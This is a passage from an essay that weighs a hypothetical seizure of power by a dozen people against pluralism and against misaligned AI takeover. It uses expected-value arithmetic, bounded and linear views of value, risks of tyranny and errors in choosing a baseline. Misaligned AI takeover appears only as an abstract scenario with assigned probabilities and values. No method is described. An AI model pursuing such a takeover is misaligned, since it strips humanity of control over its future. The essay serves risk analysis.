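The figures in the middle column nearly match the proportional losses in the first table because a misaligned takeover is worth almost nothing here, so the formula is close to (P − C) / P. If the dozen would destroy 75% of the value of pluralism, they would have to prevent a roughly 75% risk of misaligned takeover to make up for it.

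Overrating pluralism can lead to the wrong choice when the takeover risk is high. Someone who values pluralism at 0.08 when its true value is 0.03 would reject the dozen at a takeover risk of 50%, although their regime would be the better choice if it removed that risk. At a risk of 20%, they would be right to reject the dozen with either value. The dozen would be the better choice only if pluralism were worth less than 0.025, which is under a third of the original estimate.

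The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. The formula uses the risk of AI takeover, which is slightly different, since AI could kill that many people without taking over, or take over without killing them. But if the takeover risk were 10%, pluralism would have to be worth less than about 0.022 for the dozen to break even, which is barely more than the value of their own regime. Some people who work on existential risk think a loss of control is more likely than not, and for them the difference between 0.08 and 0.03 can be decisive.

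The critic of pluralism also has to ask whether the same criticism lowers the value of the dozen's regime. For example, if human values turn out to be further from the right ones than we thought, both futures probably get worse. Halving P to 0.04 reduces the break-even risk to 51%, but halving both P and C leaves it at 77%. The critic therefore needs a reason that applies specifically to shared power, such as failed trade, war or weapons that anyone can build.

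One such reason is the takeover risk itself. MacAskill, drawing on work by Trammell, points out that a world that needs saving is likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways, so its future is probably worth less than average even if somebody saves it. In a world with a 76% risk of AI takeover, pluralism would be unlikely to go well even if no takeover happened. If the value of pluralism falls steadily from 0.08 in a world with no takeover risk to 0.03 in one where a takeover is certain, the break-even risk is about 61% rather than 76%. The dozen's regime might also be worse in such a world, which would raise the break-even risk again.

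### When value has a ceiling

All these results depend on how far the dozen fall short of pluralism, and a bounded view of value can make that gap much smaller. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi give a simple example:

V = f(total wellbeing)

Total wellbeing is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and f is a function that always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a ceiling, such as the hyperbolic tangent. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and the common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy people, scores 0.80. Half as much wellbeing would score 0.50, and twice as much would score 0.98. Beyond that, settling billions more galaxies could add at most another 0.02.

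Many people's intuitions fit a bounded view. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that, by common sense, it is ever worth trading a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. On a linear view, that trade can be a good one. In an illustration by Forethought, the utopia scores 0.8 on a bounded view but 0.0001 on an unbounded one. On the unbounded view, a gamble with a 0.1% chance of the best feasible future would be worth ten times as much as the utopia.

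Suppose the dozen create something close to the common-sense utopia, worth 0.80, and pluralism would be worth 0.90. The dozen then destroy 0.10, or 11% of the value of pluralism. With the hyperbolic tangent, that gap corresponds to about a third more wellbeing under pluralism. If a misaligned takeover is still worth 0.001, the break-even risk drops from 76% to 11%. At a takeover risk of 20%, the future without the dozen is worth 0.72 on average, so they add 0.08 if they remove the risk. The observer who called their regime a rescue therefore has a much stronger case if value has a low ceiling and the dozen are reliably kind.

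But a ceiling on value has this effect only if it applies to the difference that humanity makes, and is low enough for humanity to get near it. If it applies instead to the whole universe, and the universe contains many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so someone who accepts this view should judge the dozen much as someone with a linear view would.

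Even then, a lot depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose it scores them separately, weights them equally, and places the common-sense utopia more than halfway to the ceiling. Forethought calculates that if a civilisation filled all 10^22 reachable stars, and only one part in 10^22 of what it created was bad, the bads would outweigh more than half of the best possible score. A regime that was kind to humans but kept one star system of suffering digital workers would fail by this standard.

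Someone unsure which view is right might average them. If they think the linear and bounded views are equally likely, the dozen's regime is worth 0.41 on average and pluralism 0.49, so the loss is 16%. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on both views, and Forethought points out that this is arbitrary. If that gap were 100 times as important on the linear view, the loss would be 69%.

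### Outcomes below zero

The bounded case has also left out cruelty so far. Add a 5% chance that the dozen's regime becomes a tyranny worth −10, and its expected value falls sharply:

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.76 − 0.50 = 0.26

The loss compared with pluralism and the break-even risk both rise from 11% to 71%. Herd's range of 1 to 10% for the chance of a horrible outcome would put the regime's value between 0.69 and −0.28, with the value reaching zero at about 7.4%.

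A tyranny can score −10 even though the best possible future scores only 1. MacAskill and Assadi explain why with a case they call Common-sense Infernotopia. In this future, people or some other power use all the resources of the solar system to support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone can let this future happen or use a technology that might painlessly end civilisation before the suffering starts. If the technology fails, ten times as many beings will suffer.

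If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if its chance of success is above 90%. If badness instead has a floor, and the first hell is already so close to it that the larger one counts as only 5% worse, a chance of just under 5% is enough. Accepting those odds seems far too reckless with the extra victims. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that one can always make a terrible future twice as bad by making it much bigger, whereas a wonderful future ten times as large does not seem nearly ten times as good.

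Forethought gives another argument against a floor. On a view that scores goods and bads separately, once a world is close to the floor, adding any amount of suffering makes almost no difference to its score. On such a view, it could be right to create vastly more suffering for the sake of a few extra happy lives.

A 5% chance of a ruler who would want anything like this is not far-fetched. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11% to 14% of respondents wanted evil people to suffer unbearably for ever, thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it, and would have people build a hell if none existed. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% held all three views. Answering a survey is very different from building a hell, people might change their minds after reflection, and we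 can't infer from the survey how bad the resulting regime would be. But the essay warns that fanatics resist reflection, and that the worst futures may come from AI that faithfully obeys a fanatic rather than from misaligned AI.

According to the essay, pluralism might also last forever with fanatics controlling a substantial part of the universe. Suppose they hold 5% of all resources and do as much harm per unit as a fanatical sole ruler would. If badness grows in proportion to resources, they subtract 0.50, as much as a 5% chance of a tyranny worth −10. Pluralism then falls from 0.90 to 0.40 if we score goods and bads separately. Against this lower baseline, the dozen's regime, at 0.26, loses 35% of the value rather than 71%.

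The variance argument applies to cruelty as it does to good values. Shared power is better here only if it makes cruelty less common or easier to restrain, and there are reasons to expect both. People who seize power are probably more ruthless than average, and in a pluralistic world others could forbid torture or pay fanatics to give it up, whereas nobody could stop a sole ruler. But fanatics often regard compromise as betrayal, so paying them may not work, and if a pluralistic world let everyone do as they liked with their own galaxies, having more people in power would do little to restrain cruelty.

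Small probabilities of terrible outcomes can also dominate the calculation. In Forethought's illustration of a view with a ceiling on value but no floor, the worst feasible future scores −10,000. A one in 12,500 chance of that future would cancel out a regime otherwise worth 0.80. MacAskill and Assadi note that on such views, human survival itself may have negative expected value, because the reachable universe could contain vastly more suffering than happiness could offset under the ceiling. They count this as an objection to relying on a low ceiling, and it is at least as much a reason to doubt the view as to welcome extinction.

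### Choosing a baseline for the question

On the linear view, each baseline is useful for something, and people can avoid a lot of confusion by deciding what they want to know before choosing one.

Someone deciding whether to call the takeover an existential catastrophe should compare the dozen's regime with what people could reasonably have expected without it. In the linear case, this is the mixed baseline, and the loss is 64%. That passes a threshold of 50% but not one of 90%. Measured against ideal pluralism, the loss would be 98%, above both thresholds, but only because the world was already unlikely to reach the ideal. On the bounded view without tyranny, the loss is 11%, below both.

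To rank the dozen's takeover against other risks, we need to use the same baseline for every risk. 80,000 Hours rates power-seeking AI takeover as its top problem and AI-enabled power concentration as one of the most pressing. We can compare them against a future in which neither happens, which is worth about 0.069 if we keep the earlier 50 to 30 ratio between expected pluralism and today's order. The dozen destroy 0.049 of this and a misaligned AI takeover destroys 0.068, so the misaligned takeover is about 1.4 times as bad. If a misaligned takeover has a 10% chance of happening, the dozen's regime would need a 14% chance to cause the same expected loss.

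Against ideal pluralism, the two losses would be 0.88 and 0.899, so the risks look almost equally bad. A baseline that is too high exaggerates every loss and hides the differences between bad futures, so their ranking depends almost entirely on how likely each one is. A funder would then need to consider how far money could change each probability, which does not depend on the baseline.

Ranking does not require a yes-or-no label either. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, recommends working on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. With the mixed baseline, a project that cut the probability of the dozen's regime by about 0.16 percentage points would reach that threshold.

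The baseline for a policy decision is whatever would happen without the policy. Guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2017) defines it as the best assessment of the world in the absence of the proposed action, and MacAskill and Assadi's ΔEV formula makes the same kind of comparison. The world without the policy may still include safety measures that other people will adopt. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that nobody will limit dangerous AI unless a new policy passes.

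Take a law that puts all advanced AI development into one government project. Suppose that it raises the chance of the dozen's regime from 10% to 25%, cuts the chance of a misaligned takeover from 20% to 12%, and cuts the chance of pluralism from 70% to 63%. Its effect is:

change in expected value = 0.15 × 0.02 − 0.08 × 0.001 − 0.07 × P

The law reduces expected value by about 0.0027 if pluralism is worth 0.08, but increases it by about 0.0008 if pluralism is worth 0.03. The effect changes sign when pluralism is worth about 0.042, so in this case someone who overrates pluralism could oppose a law that would increase expected value.

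The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, advises analysts who face an uncertain future to compare the alternatives with each distinct baseline. That is good advice here, because an average alone would hide that the verdict changes at 0.042. Someone voting on the law still needs to combine the results, using the best available estimate of P.

### Three errors

Comparing a best case with an average case is a mistake. The economist Harold Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach" in 1969, criticising comparisons of a flawed existing institution with an ideal one. He preferred to compare institutions that could really exist. *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (Conversable Economist, 2021) explains that comparing institutions that could really exist can still involve an ideal, as long as every practical alternative is measured against it. In the linear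 case, the dozen fall short of ideal pluralism by 0.88 and expected pluralism falls short of it by 0.82, so the difference between them is 0.06, the same as in a direct comparison.

Cole (2013) finds it ironic that Demsetz's own 1967 paper on property rights was a perfect example of this error, which he condemned two years later. Defenders of the dozen can make it too. A regime worth 0.02 on average might include a 2% chance of a saintly ruler who achieves 0.90. Comparing that ruler with expected pluralism makes concentrated power look eleven times better.

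People also go wrong when they assume survival on only one side of a comparison. In the bounded case, suppose a defender counts the 20% risk of an AI takeover in the world without the dozen, which lowers its value to 0.72, and compares this with a secure regime worth 0.80. The dozen then seem to add 0.08, but this ignores the chance that they fail. If their bid for power has a 20% chance of starting a war that kills everyone and a 10% chance of leaving their own AI systems in control, the bid is worth 0.56 and destroys 0.16. Assuming survival on both sides gives a loss of 0.10. This is consistent, but it answers a different question, which is how the two futures compare if each lasts. Davidson's comparison of human and AI usurpers, for Forethought, avoids the mistake of assuming survival on only one side.

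The hardest error to notice is a change of baseline in the middle of an argument. In the linear case, the dozen destroy 98% of the future's value relative to ideal pluralism, and a misaligned takeover destroys 98% relative to today's order. Someone who overlooks the different baselines might conclude that the two are equally bad, though the dozen's regime is worth twenty times as much as the takeover. A defender of the dozen might make the same error by saying that they multiply the future's value by twenty and destroy only 60% of it. The gain is relative to a misaligned takeover, while the loss is relative to today's order. In absolute terms, the dozen gain 0.019 if they prevent a takeover and lose 0.03 if they replace today's order. If those are the only two alternatives, the dozen increase expected value only if the takeover was more than about 61% likely.
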